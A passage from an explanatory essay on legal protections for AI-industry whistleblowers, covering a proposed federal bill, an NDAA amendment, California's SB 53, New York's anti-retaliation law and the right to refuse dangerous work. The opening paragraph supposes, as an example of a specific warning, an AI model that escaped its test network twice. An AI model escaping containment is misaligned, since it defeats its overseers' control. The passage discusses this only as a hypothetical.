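A danger could meet this standard even if it is uncertain, but it might not if it is vague. "The model could end the world" describes a huge harm but not how it would happen. "The model got out of its test network twice last week, and we plan to run it again on Monday" is far more specific, even if nobody knows what the model would do next. Cantrill wants specific warnings like this, and they are more likely to meet the standard.

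The bill would also stop companies from using a contract to remove these rights or to force a dispute into private arbitration. Kokotajlo could then have gone to Congress or a regulator no matter what he had signed. But the bill doesn't protect people who speak to the press, so a non-disparagement agreement could still have stopped him from doing that.

The bill's remedies may be too small at AI companies, where employees get much of their pay in shares. Suppose a researcher on $300,000 loses a year's salary and unvested shares worth $2 million. Double back pay would come to $600,000 if a court counted only the salary. The bill doesn't mention shares, although a court could include them in damages.

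In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the 2027 defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. That gave the proposal its best chance of a vote but didn't guarantee its inclusion in the bill. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, none devoted to AI. Any whistleblower section would have to be part of a broader division, and the amendment may not have survived. A separate draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has its own section against retaliation.

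### Refusing a task

SB 53, the EU directive and the proposed Act all protect people who pass on information, but none expressly protects someone who only declines to do a piece of work. An employee who reports a danger and then refuses the task is only partly protected, because the company can say it dismissed her for the refusal. She would be wise to put the report in writing before refusing.

California's general labour law protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to publish a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so the labour law could protect a tester who refused an order to write one.

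The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* goes further, barring employers from punishing anyone who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that the person reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The practice doesn't have to be illegal, and the law covers individual contractors. A red-teamer in New York who refused to approve a chatbot that readily explained how to make anthrax would have a good case.

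Even there, the law protects people who refuse because of danger, but not those who refuse only because they disagree morally. The people who resigned over military contracts mostly objected to what governments would do with a working system. A court might not regard foreign soldiers, or Americans under surveillance, as a public whose health or safety is at risk.

Medicine has broader protection for conscience. Since the 1970s, federal law has barred many US hospitals that receive public money from punishing doctors and nurses who refuse on moral or religious grounds to help with abortions. Google could easily follow a similar rule for weapons and surveillance by moving engineers who object to other products, but a company that makes only targeting software could hardly employ someone who wouldn't work on it. A workable rule might therefore require large employers to offer other work where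 they have it.

No such rule exists for AI. If the engineer's colleague works in New York and refuses because wrongful stops by armed officers could get someone hurt, she has an arguable case. But if she refuses because she thinks the police should not question people at a protest, the company can probably fire her.
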